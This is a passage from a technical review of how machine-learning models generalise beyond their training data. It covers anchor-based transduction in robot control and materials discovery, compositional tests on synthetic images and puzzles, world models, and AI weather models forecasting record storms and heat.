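2. Starting from recorded situations, it uses this model to simulate several steps backwards. The steps keep roughly the same direction, so they tend to lead away from the records.
3. It trains a separate policy to retrace these steps towards the records.
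4. For each new situation, it simulates a few steps of this policy and uses the end point as the anchor.

The anchor should therefore resemble the records, and the difference should be no larger than a few steps can produce. The researchers added the method to four existing algorithms and tested them on simulated running and hopping robots. They normalised the scores so that an expert policy scores about 100:

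| Algorithm | Average score alone | With anchors | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 61.6 | 64.0 | 10 of 12 |
| IQL | 77.0 | 77.3 | 3 of 9 |
| MOPO | 67.2 | 70.1 | 7 of 12 |
| MOBILE | 70.6 | 74.8 | 9 of 12 |

The average gains are small, and results vary widely between tasks. With MOPO, for example, the score rose from 74.9 to 101.4 on one hopping task and fell from 62.8 to 39.5 on another. IQL's slight average gain comes entirely from one task, and its average over the other eight fell.

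The choice of anchor mattered more than the average gains suggest. When the researchers replaced the learned search with a simpler rule based on that of Netanyahu and colleagues, CQL's average fell to 48.4, well below its score without anchors. The rule compared only 30 randomly chosen candidates, to keep the amount of computation similar. Thirty is very few for robots whose situations are described by 11 or 17 numbers. The result therefore shows that a poor search can do harm, but the original rule might still work with more candidates.

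These experiments are far from the theorem's conditions. The system passes the inner product through another small network, whose output need not have low rank. Its anchors are simulated situations that may not occur in the records. Nobody knows whether the best actions have low rank in this form. The benchmark also does not set aside a region for testing, so a higher score may come partly from better choices in familiar situations.

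### Materials with record properties

Engineers often want a material that is stiffer or conducts heat better than any they know. *Known Unknowns* tests whether bilinear transduction can pick out such materials from a list of candidates. The paper holds out the 5% of materials with the highest value of each property and trains on most of the rest. It describes solids by their chemical composition and molecules by calculated features.

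They also changed the training procedure so that the anchor always had a lower value than the material being predicted. The predictor was therefore trained only to predict upwards from an anchor, which suits a test in which every held-out value is above the training range.

The method had the lowest average error on 10 of the 12 properties of solids and on all four properties of molecules, though several margins were within the statistical uncertainty. On one data set for the bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, its error was 47.4 gigapascals (GPa), compared with 59.3 GPa for CrabNet, a specialised network for predicting properties from composition. The largest gain was for the energy of dissolving a molecule in water, where its error was 0.08, compared with 0.42 for the best alternative.

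Average error does not show whether a method would find the best candidates. The researchers therefore also measured the share of held-out materials that each method identified as exceptional:

| Property | Best alternative | Bilinear transduction |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, AFLOW data | 20% | 34% |
| Bulk modulus, Materials Project data | 31% | 50% |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 6% | 78% |
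| Solubility in water | 36% | 27% |
| Band gap, measured | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Yield strength of steel | 0% | 0% |

A method could improve this share by raising all its predictions, so the researchers also checked how well each method ranked a mixture of ordinary and exceptional materials. They gave extra weight to false alarms among the ordinary materials to reflect how common those materials are. For the bulk modulus in the Materials Project data, the precision of the top-ranked group was 60%, compared with 22% for the best alternative. Raising every prediction equally would not change the ranking, so at least this gain came from something else.

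On ordinary materials, however, bilinear transduction had a larger error than CrabNet for all 12 properties of solids, and its error for the yield strength of steel was about three times as large. For the six properties in the AFLOW data, the researchers searched over network settings and reported the best result on the held-out materials. Someone looking for an unknown material could not choose settings this way, although the researchers found that the settings made little difference.

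It is also unclear how far these tests required extrapolation. If composition determines a property, then removing the highest values removes the inputs that produce them, so the test inputs are out of support. But they may lie in small gaps between training materials. In one example, the test material was B₄ReU. The method chose BiHoPd as the anchor because the difference between it and B₄ReU resembled the difference between two training materials, BiDyPd and B₄ReTh. B₄ReTh is the test material with thorium in place of uranium. The method may therefore have succeeded partly because the training data contained similar compounds.

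Sorting materials by their outputs also does not establish the coverage or the low rank that the theorem requires.

### Whole tasks as anchors

Ousherovitch and Wang's Relational Task Extrapolator uses a whole known task as the anchor. Unlike the robot and grasping predictors of Netanyahu and colleagues, it receives a few labelled examples of what it must predict. These examples can rule out some of the functions that fit the training data, so its tests are easier in this respect.

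For numerical functions, an ordinary network receives an input, the anchor tasks' outputs, a few examples from the new task and a description of how the tasks differ. It is trained on pairs of known tasks. To find an anchor for a new task, the method briefly trains a small network on the available examples, converts its weights or gradients into a vector, and searches for known tasks with similar vectors.

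When tasks differ in a more complicated way, another network proposes several combinations of an anchor and a change. The method tries each combination on the new task's examples and keeps the one with the smallest error. Training then requires labels showing how known tasks are related, such as which two functions combine to make a third.

The next table compares the method with networks that had no anchor, and with versions that received the correct anchor and change:

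| Test | Measure | No anchor | Chosen anchor and change | Correct anchor and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave plus a trend | squared error | 0.28 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| Polynomials of degree nine | squared error | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| New combinations of functions | squared error | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sparse parity | correct answers | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% |
| String functions | correct answers | 19.8% | 45.3% | 76.0% |

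The sine test comes closest to the theorem's conditions. Each task was a sine wave of fixed period plus a straight line. The line's slope was between 0.1 and 0.3 in training and between 0.3 and 0.4 at test, so the test range extended beyond the training range by half its width. Changing the slope only adds the change in slope times the input, which is a low-rank relation. But the network did not have a bilinear form, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it.

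A network given the correct new slope but no anchor still had an error of 0.25, so information about how the new task differed was not enough. With an anchor, the network had a wave to copy and only needed to change the trend.

A test on quadratic functions shows that the anchor can account for almost all of the gain. These are average squared errors outside the training range:

| Version | Error |
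|---|---|
| No anchor | about 105,000 |
| Nearby anchor and the correct difference | 1,097 |
| Nearby anchor, with the difference set to zero | 1,159 |
| Random anchor | 1,323 |
| Distant anchor | 2,326 |

Removing the difference had little effect, given the statistical uncertainty. The network could apparently infer most of the change from the anchor and the new task's examples. This test therefore gives little evidence that the network learned to apply differences, even though its error was about a hundred times smaller with an anchor than without one.

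Ousherovitch and Wang also tried to predict further from the training data by applying several small changes in a row. For a sine wave with a trend, this gave lower errors than a network without an anchor, but the errors accumulated quickly. The error was 5.75 after three steps, compared with 10.28 for the network without an anchor. After four steps, in a region still further away, it was 14.91, compared with 21.35.

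### Choosing the anchor and applying the difference

We can separate two sources of error by comparing the versions that received the correct anchor and change with those that had to choose them. Errors that remain with the correct anchor and change come from applying them, while the additional error in the other versions comes from choosing the wrong anchor or change.

For polynomials of degree nine, the anchor was a polynomial of degree eight and the change was one extra term. The total error was 0.37, and it fell to 0.05 when the network was given the correct anchor and change, so most of the error came from choosing them. In a separate set of runs, giving the network the correct anchor and change reduced the error only from 0.73 to 0.35, so about half of the error came from applying the change. This share is surprisingly large, since the correct calculation is to add one known term. A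 random anchor raised the error to 4.67, over three times that of a network with no anchor.

To test new combinations of functions, Ousherovitch and Wang trained the method on, for example, polynomials of sines and then had it recognise a sine of a polynomial. When they accepted the first proposal without checking it against the new task's examples, the error in these runs rose from 0.58 to 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 of a network with no anchor, so the method's advantage depended on the check.

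The sparse parity test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024. Each task has a hidden set of positions in a string of eight bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The hidden sets had two to five positions in training and six in testing. The answer for six positions follows from the answer for five of them and the value of the bit at the remaining position.

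The model received the anchor's answer and the value of the extra bit in its prompt. These two values have only four possible combinations, and training can cover them all. With the right anchor, the problem is no longer out of support, which explains the score of 100%. The full method lost accuracy only in choosing the anchor and the bit. A wrong set of positions gives the right answer half the time, so a score of 66.1% suggests that the method found a correct anchor and bit in only about a third of cases.

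A few examples can't always identify the right set, and even a better search couldn't choose reliably between sets that fit all the examples equally well. The search could end with any of 246 sets of one to six positions. Each wrong set has an even chance of agreeing with any one random example, so on average about eight wrong sets would still fit after five examples, and about 0.2 after ten.

The string test used Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and 33 simple functions, such as reversing a word or removing its vowels. Ousherovitch and Wang combined the functions in pairs, held out a random 20% of the pairs, and gave the model three examples of each held-out pair. The model answered 19.8% of the questions correctly when it predicted the result directly, and 30.2% when it reasoned step by step and took the most common of 16 answers. The anchor method searched for two functions that would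 explain the examples and showed the model how each one worked, labelling it with a meaningless name. With this method, the model answered 45.3% correctly.

When the prompt contained the correct two functions, the score was 76.0%, so choosing the functions accounted for about 31 percentage points of the loss and applying them for 24. Unlike the parity model, this one still had to carry out two operations on a new word.

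This out-of-combination test has generous coverage, because each function appeared in many other training pairs. But the theorem concerns numerical outputs, squared error and low-rank predictors. Applying one string function after another does not obviously have a low-rank form, and Ousherovitch and Wang did not build one into the language model.

The method can work with fewer labels about how the tasks are related. In one version, the model first trained on the individual functions, then predicted which pair had produced each training task, and scored 40.6%. Another version received the correct pairs for a quarter of the training tasks and scored 41.7%. Both did better than step-by-step reasoning with voting but needed considerably more computation during training.

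## Experiments that hold out values or combinations of known factors

Nobody knew exactly which region the training compounds covered, so it was hard to tell how far the record-breaking materials lay from the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. They choose factors, such as shape, colour and position, and have a program draw an image for every combination. They then remove some combinations or some values from the training set, so they know exactly what is new in each test.

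### Squares missing from half of the picture

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, used dSprites, a collection of small black-and-white images of a single shape. Five factors describe each image: shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then redraw it from those numbers, and tested them on three kinds of gap:

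| Withheld from training | What is new at test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipses of one range of sizes and rotations in one corner | one combination of all five factors | the networks redrew them |
| All squares in the right half | the pairing of shape and position | the networks failed |
| All shapes in the right half | the position | the networks failed |

The first two tests are out of combination, and only the third involves new values. The networks' success therefore depended more on the size of the gap than on the kind of novelty. The first gap was one of 243 equal blocks of factor ranges, so the training set contained images very similar to the held-out ones. Montero and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on overall similarity to training images.

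The degree to which a network's representation was disentangled, with each internal number corresponding to one factor, made no difference to its success at recombination, although many researchers had expected disentanglement to help. It did affect the errors. When the target was a square on the right, the less disentangled networks tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there. Montero and colleagues also trained the drawing half of a network alone, with the true factors as input, and it too failed to draw squares on the right.

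The theory of low-rank tables suggests one reason. Consider a pixel near the right edge. It is black in every training image of a square, and in every image of another shape on the left. In a table of shapes against positions, the top-left block for this pixel contains only zeros, so it can't be used to fill in the missing block. A network could still succeed if it kept a shape's outline the same when the shape moved, but the training loss does not require this. This can't be the whole explanation, because Montero and colleagues report the same limit on colour images of three-dimensional shapes, where the withheld combination was of a shape and a colour.

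A different architecture helps in some cases. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) found that Slot Attention, a network that represents each object separately, could generalise to some held-out combinations of shape and position, such as squares on the right, but still had difficulty with combinations of shape and rotation. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and combinatorial generalisation as unclear.

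In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied the reverse task, estimating an image's factors with a network. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, including networks with built-in symmetries and networks pretrained on photographs. In one test, they withheld a corner of the space of factors, such as large hearts and small squares. In others, they withheld factor values, either at regular intervals within the range or at one end of it.

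All the approaches had difficulty with these tests. When one factor took a value that was missing from training, the models tended to estimate a value within the training range. For example, a network trained on small and medium hearts would underestimate the size of a large one. The models usually still estimated the other factors accurately.

### More images or more varied images

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* tests whether collecting more data closes such gaps. It distinguishes between adding images of combinations already in the training set and adding new combinations. Each experiment uses two factors with the same number of values, and each value of one factor appears in training with a fixed number of values of the other. The networks then have to identify the values of both factors in images of the remaining combinations.

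When two factors have three values each, and training pairs each value with two values of the other factor, training covers six of the nine combinations. Networks trained from scratch scored nearly 100% on these six. On the other three, accuracy at recognising coloured handwritten digits fell to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. The networks had apparently learned to use an image's colour to rule out digits never shown in that colour during training, which works for every training image but rules out the correct digit in every test image.

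The researchers then used up to four times as many images, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. But each value in this test was paired with only one value of the other factor. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a network can get both labels right on every training image by using colour alone. Any number of such images would fit both this rule and the intended one, so the result follows from the two-function argument. A supplementary test provides better evidence. It used photographs of objects on a robot arm and paired each value with two others, and more images still did not help.

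More varied combinations did help, even when the total number of images stayed the same. The next table shows how the networks changed as training covered a larger share of the combinations. The second column gives the accuracy of a simple linear classifier that the researchers trained on the network's internal representation, using images of all combinations:

| Combinations in training | Factors recoverable from the representation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
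|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | less than 80% | about chance |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the representation contains all the information needed to name both factors, but the network's own classifier, which learned only from the training combinations, often names them incorrectly. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test images to choose when to stop training.

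### When representations add up

In the networks trained on over 75% of the combinations, the representation of an image was close to a sum of one vector for its shape and another for its colour. The vector for a red circle can then be calculated from three others:

$$\text{red circle} = \text{red square} + \text{blue circle} - \text{blue square}$$

This is the rule for filling in an additive table, with vectors in place of numbers. The paper's result that two partners per value can be enough for a linear classifier depends on it. Let $m$ be the average vector over all combinations, and let $m + u_i + v_j$ be the vector for shape $i$ and colour $j$, where the $u_i$ sum to zero and so do the $v_j$.

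1. Pair the values in a ring: shape 1 with colours 1 and 2, shape 2 with colours 2 and 3, and so on, until the last shape has the last colour and colour 1. With equally many images of each pairing, every shape and colour is equally common, so the average over the training images is $m$.
2. Subtracting $m$ from the average vector for each pairing gives the $2n$ sums $u_i + v_j$, where $n$ is the number of values per factor. Only $2n - 1$ of these equations are independent, because one could add a vector to every $u_i$ and subtract it from every $v_j$ without changing any sum. The requirement that the $u_i$ sum to zero removes this freedom. (The printed proof wrongly calls the $2n$ equations independent, but an earlier lemma supplies the missing requirement.)
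3. Suppose no direction can be built both from differences between shapes and from differences between colours. Then each sum splits into a shape part and a colour part in only one way, and a linear classifier can identify both.

The proof assumes that the representation is already additive, and gives no way to obtain such a representation when each value appears with two partners in training. The networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only when trained on more than 75% of the combinations. The experiments also don't establish that additivity caused the higher accuracy, since additivity and accuracy both rose as the training combinations became more varied.

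### How much a test image shares with training

With more than two factors, unseen combinations can differ in how many factor values they share with the closest training image. If training lacks only small red cubes, a small red cube still shares two of its three values with a small red sphere from training. If training has no red cubes, no small cubes and no small red objects, a small red cube shares at most one value with any training image.

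Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, grade test sets by their similarity to the training data. Their index $c$ is the smallest number of factor values that any test image shares with its closest training image. With $I$ factors, $c = 0$ means unseen values, $c = I$ means familiar combinations, and the levels in between mean unseen combinations that are more similar to the training data as $c$ rises. They trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and kept the amount of training data the same at every level.

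Accuracy generally rose with $c$. On dSprites and a set of coloured three-dimensional shapes, most networks scored about 100% on unseen combinations when $c$ was at least 2, but did much worse when $c$ was 1. Montero and colleagues had found the same difference between small and large gaps in the training data. So two tests on "unseen combinations" may give opposite results simply because one withholds more combinations than the other.

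No network succeeded at $c = 0$, but this was almost certain because the networks were classifiers with a separate output for each value. If a value never occurs in training, every training example lowers its score. The tests by Schott and colleagues are more informative about unseen values, because their models predicted numbers and could have predicted one outside the training range.

Camposampiero and colleagues also tried to stop the factors from interfering with one another. One design uses a completely separate network for each factor. A cheaper one separates only the first layer and the final classifier, and shares everything in between. The figures are the percentages of images of unseen combinations for which the network named every factor correctly:

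| Images | One network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects on a robot arm | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Abstract puzzle figures | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Drawings of cars | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| Scenes of simple solids | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |
| Additional weights | – | 6–16% | 300–600% |

The gains are large, and training up to 240 times longer did not produce similar ones. However, neither design removes the underlying ambiguity. If most training cubes are blue, a network that only has to name shapes can still use the colour blue as a clue. Camposampiero and colleagues note that their designs encourage independence between factors without guaranteeing it.

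### Puzzles with new rules

*Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) uses the rules of a puzzle as factors instead of visual features. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6. It also follows two to four extra rules from a pool of 49, and each set of extra rules defines a "world". One rule might forbid repeats along a diagonal, while another might require each number in row 6 to be 3 more than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping from 6 back to 1. A small network with about a million weights trains on puzzles from 500 worlds.

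The network learns the rules in one of two ways. It receives either a symbolic description, with separate symbols for features such as the type of rule and whether it concerns rows or columns, or two solved puzzles from the same world. A third version receives neither and has to infer the rules from the numbers already in the grid. These are the percentages of puzzles that each version solved completely:

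| What is new | No information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The full set of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Pairings of rules from two groups kept apart in training | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had occurred together in pairs | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never occurred together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

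The second and third rows both test out-of-combination generalisation, because every rule had appeared in training. In the second row, most pairs of rules had probably appeared together in some training world. In the third, the rules were split into two groups, and no training world combined rules from both, much like the robot data in which light objects went only to near goals and heavy ones only to far goals.

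Gangloff and Hůla then added worlds that mixed the two groups, keeping the total at 500 and the test puzzles the same:

| Training worlds that mix the groups | Test pairings seen in training | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| 5 | 5% | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| 25 | 34% | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| 100 | 64% | 96.6 | 95.8 |
| 373 | 86% | 98.5 | 97.0 |

With 25 mixed worlds, both versions solved about nine puzzles in ten, although two thirds of the cross-group pairings in the test worlds had never occurred in training. Seeing some pairings must have helped with others, much as a single push of a heavy object to a near goal connected two separate blocks of the additive table.

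To test new rules, Gangloff and Hůla withheld five rules that link a pair of columns, and varied how many training worlds contained any of ten similar rules. Without such worlds, the network had learned to link rows and had trained on other rules about columns, but never on a rule that links columns. The version with a description then solved only 34.6% of the test puzzles, far fewer than the version without any information. It solved 48.0% with 25 such worlds, which included all ten similar rules, and 79.0% with 100 worlds containing the same ten rules. The network therefore needed many training worlds with linked columns, not just enough to cover all ten rules.

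A network that always receives a correct description never has to work out the rules from the grid, which may explain why an unfamiliar description did harm. A further test by Gangloff and Hůla supports this explanation. When they removed the description from a random half of the training puzzles, the score on the hardest test rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, above the 52.1% reached without any information, while the score on new sets of familiar rules fell only from 98.3% to 96.5%. They tested only one kind of network. The size of the gap between the two main versions also depends on training. After a shorter training run, the version with examples solved 75.7% of puzzles with new sets of rules, while the version with a description solved 94.5%.

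### Familiar factors, unfamiliar images

A network that receives images has no direct access to the factors behind them. If different combinations of factors always produce different images, as Schott and colleagues assume, every unseen combination produces an image that could not have occurred in training. A test that is out of combination for the experimenter, who knows the factors, is therefore out of support for the network, which may fail to recognise the factors before it can recombine them. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) had already examined whether the failure arises in the encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into an internal representation.

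Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *AnyGoal* with world models, which are learned simulators that predict the result of an action. A planner tries sequences of actions in the simulator and picks one that should reach the goal. In the Push-T task, the training data show an expert pushing a T-shaped block into a target position. In one of the new tasks, Avoid-T, the planner must instead steer to a corner without touching the block.

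Nam and colleagues checked that each factor and each action stayed within the range of the training data, while many of their combinations became rare. Their checks measure how densely the training data cover a region, so the tests include rare combinations as well as impossible ones under the training distribution. They then compared simulators that receive images with simulators that receive the true positions and angles. The first two columns of results in this table come from image-based simulators, LeWorldModel and the Sensorimotor World Model. The last comes from a similar prediction network that received the true state. The figures are the percentages of attempts that reached the goal:

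| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| Avoid the block | 27.3 | 85.3 | 100 |
| Place the block across the target | 46.0 | 32.0 | 70.7 |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7 | 50.7 | 81.3 |
| Insert a peg (training task) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Avoid the peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 92.0 |
| Pull the peg out | 6.0 | 24.0 | 16.7 |

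On Avoid-T, LeWorldModel's success rate fell by 57 points. The true-state version reached every goal, so the failure must have come from how LeWorldModel handled images. The Sensorimotor World Model received the same images and did as well as it had on its training task, so unfamiliar images did not make failure inevitable. That model also learns to infer which action led from one state to the next, which may have made its representation more useful for control.

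The true-state version also did worse when the task required moving the block or the peg. It received no images, so unfamiliar images can't explain these failures. Its one-step prediction error was 476 times as large as on Push-T for placing the block across the target, compared with 1.2 times for avoiding the block. The 476-fold ratio is so high partly because the error on Push-T was tiny.

A comparison with true states only imperfectly isolates the effect of unfamiliar images, because processing images can cause planning errors even when the images are familiar. In a navigation task where only the agent's position changes, a new route produces no new kind of image. Three of the five image-based simulators lost 9 to 17 points on new routes, while the true-state versions kept a success rate of 100%. Image-based simulators can also do better than true-state versions. On a training task with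 a robot arm and a cube, the Sensorimotor World Model succeeded in 72.7% of attempts and the similar true-state version in only 30.0%.

Expert data create a further difficulty, because if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a simulator can ignore the action and still predict every training step correctly. The state-action pairs then lie on a thin surface, like the robot pushes whose distance was always proportional to mass, and in general no set of product blocks fits inside it. Nam and colleagues found signs of this problem in trained simulators. Where the expert's goal strongly restricted its actions, substituting a different action changed the predictions less.

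They also give a condition under which new combinations are harmless. Suppose each part of the next state depends on only a few of the current factors and actions, and training has covered all the relevant combinations of those few. A simulator that has learned these smaller relations is then accurate even if the full combination is new. For example, when the agent moves freely, its next position depends on its current position and the action, but not on the block. During a push, the block's position and angle matter too, so training has to cover many more combinations. This would explain why the true-state version could avoid the block but often failed to place it correctly.

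### What generated data leave out

The same objection applies to most of the image experiments, but unfamiliar images cannot explain all of the failures. When Montero and colleagues gave a network the true factors, the input was a new combination of familiar values, and the network still could not draw squares on the right. The puzzle descriptions also consisted of familiar symbols that the network received directly.

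Generated data allow such comparisons because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. Gangloff and Hůla could add mixed worlds while keeping the test puzzles fixed, so the higher scores must have come from the change in training data. In records that someone else collected, a missing combination often differs from the others in several ways at once.

It is less clear how well the scores carry over to photographs. Schott and colleagues found that performance fell sharply from drawings to more realistic images. Camposampiero and colleagues measured much better results on the same photographs of objects on a robot arm, but with different networks and a different task. Even those photographs come from a controlled set-up with seven labelled factors. An ordinary street scene has no complete list of factors, so nobody can say exactly which combinations are missing. The designs with separate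 layers or networks also need a label for every factor they are meant to separate.

The same program draws the training and test images by the same rules, so a square has the same outline on the right as on the left. Experimenters can therefore be sure that a correct answer exists and follows from the rules behind the training data. With real objects, the rule may change in the missing region. If heavy objects tipped over only on long pushes, for example, and that combination was missing from training, a network that recombined its factors perfectly would still be wrong.

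## Tests on scientific records: storms and gene pairs

Records of storms and cells contain both values and combinations that are absent from a predictor's training data. A storm can be stronger than any before it anywhere on record, or only stronger than any before it in its own region. Biologists can alter a gene that was not altered in any training experiment, or alter two genes together that were altered only separately in training.

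### Removing the strongest storms

An AI weather model is a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. Repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained one such model, FourCastNet, on altered versions of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations.

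Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5. Sun and colleagues measured strength by air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or higher, and a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours to Category 5. They made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015:

| Training set | Snapshots of the global weather removed |
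|---|---|
| Full | none |
| No strong storms | all with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25%) |
| Random removal | equally many, but none with a strong storm |
| No strong Pacific storms | all with such a pressure in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | all with such a pressure in the tropical North Atlantic |

They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states of the atmosphere.

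The networks trained on the full or randomly reduced data forecast the storms fairly well, though they underestimated their strength. The networks trained without strong storms failed. The storms they forecast stopped strengthening soon after passing 988 hPa and barely went below 980 hPa. In ERA5, the pressure of Hurricane Lee in 2023 fell to about 960 hPa, according to a later article by Sun and colleagues. Almost all of the 255 forecasts for Lee from each of the first two groups fell below 970 hPa, but every forecast from the third group stayed above 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in training, the third group predicted that it would weaken.

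Random removal had little effect, so the smaller training set can't explain the failure. The networks' ordinary performance didn't reveal the failure. They were about as accurate as the other networks on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. Near the storm centres, their winds and pressures violated a physical balance that real cyclones obey, but so did those of the fully trained networks.

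### Strong storms in another ocean

Networks trained without strong storms from just one ocean region did much better in that region. They predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. They did worse than those networks on the other 10, perhaps because their training data contained fewer strong storms overall.

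Sun and colleagues describe this as generalising across ocean basins. They do not call it an out-of-combination test, but one can read it as one by taking strength and region as the two components:

| | Other oceans | Western Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Weak storms | in training | in training |
| Strong storms | in training | test only |

The failed test fits the same kind of table. Storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hPa, and all the training sets included them:

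| | Middle latitudes | Tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pressure | in training | in training |
| Pressure below 988 hPa | in training | test only |

Training covers three of the four blocks in both tables, so coverage can't explain why the networks partly succeeded in one case and failed in the other. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the physics of the storms. Heat released by condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones, and their winds rise steeply as the pressure falls. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive storms in the middle latitudes, where low pressure often comes with light winds. A network can therefore learn little about a Category 5 hurricane from a deep winter low over the North Atlantic, but a lot from a strong Pacific typhoon. Strong tropical storms are like a feature that appears only in the missing block of a table.

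The four-block theorem gives no guarantee here, because FourCastNet is not a bilinear predictor and two labels only crudely summarise its input, which has 20 variables at every point on a global grid.

### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data of several AI weather models. Two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues investigated why in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026).

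The southerly wind and the humidity were each within the range of the local training data, but their combination was new and carried more moisture northwards than any earlier event there. The training data did include many similar storms from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much moisture and rain. The paper calls learning from these storms "translocation", as opposed to "extrapolation" from weaker local storms.

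To test this explanation, they trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours. The forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 millimetres, while the forecast winds and the model's global accuracy hardly changed. The forecast for Dubai therefore depends on rainfall records from other places. But the altered data paired the conditions for heavy rain with a false, lower amount, so the experiment doesn't show what GraphCast would have predicted if those storms had been absent.

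A model can underestimate rainfall for reasons other than missing training data. GraphCast predicted maxima of 30 to 60 millimetres for five storms that brought at least 90, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. AI weather models tend to smooth out fine detail, especially in longer forecasts. A third model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead.

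### Good averages and unprecedented storms

AI models now produce some of the best hurricane forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, whose five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for the leading global physics-based system. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official five-day track forecasts by as much as 30% and matched the Center's forecasts of storm strength. According to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the model correctly predicted in October that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed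 towards Louisiana.

These results are compatible with the removal experiment. A storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and the networks trained without strong storms also predicted paths well. Isaias was only a Category 2 storm at landfall. WeatherNext Cyclones trained on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones, so Category 5 storms are rare in its training data but not absent.

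An average also gives little weight to rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 0.5% for the share of points in global climate simulations that cyclones occupy. If a model's error were the same everywhere and then tripled at those points, its global average error would rise by just 1%.

Chalumeau and colleagues compared AI models with a physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The best AI model forecast the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the ensemble did, but it still underestimated peak winds. Some of this error comes from the training data, ERA5, which also underestimates these winds. WeatherNext Cyclones also learns from observed storm strengths, and its forecasts of strength are about as accurate as those a specialised physics-based model makes a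 day later. A forecast that underestimates winds is therefore poor evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

### The dispute over record-breaking heat

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several AI models on every local record in 2018 and 2020. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid point and time separately. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than the European physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model did better on heat, cold and wind records at almost all forecast lengths. The more an event exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

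Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the two kinds of forecast represent different things. The AI models in that test minimised squared error, so each of their forecasts approximates the average of the possible outcomes, whereas the physics-based forecast is one possible course of the weather.

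As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose temperatures are normally distributed around their usual value with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A physical forecast varies by the same amount and has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error then departs from the usual value by 0.9 times as much as the physical forecast does.

| | Physical forecast | Forecast with the smallest squared error |
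|---|---|---|
| Average squared error on all days | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Average forecast on days 10 degrees warmer than usual | 9.0 degrees warmer | 8.1 degrees warmer |
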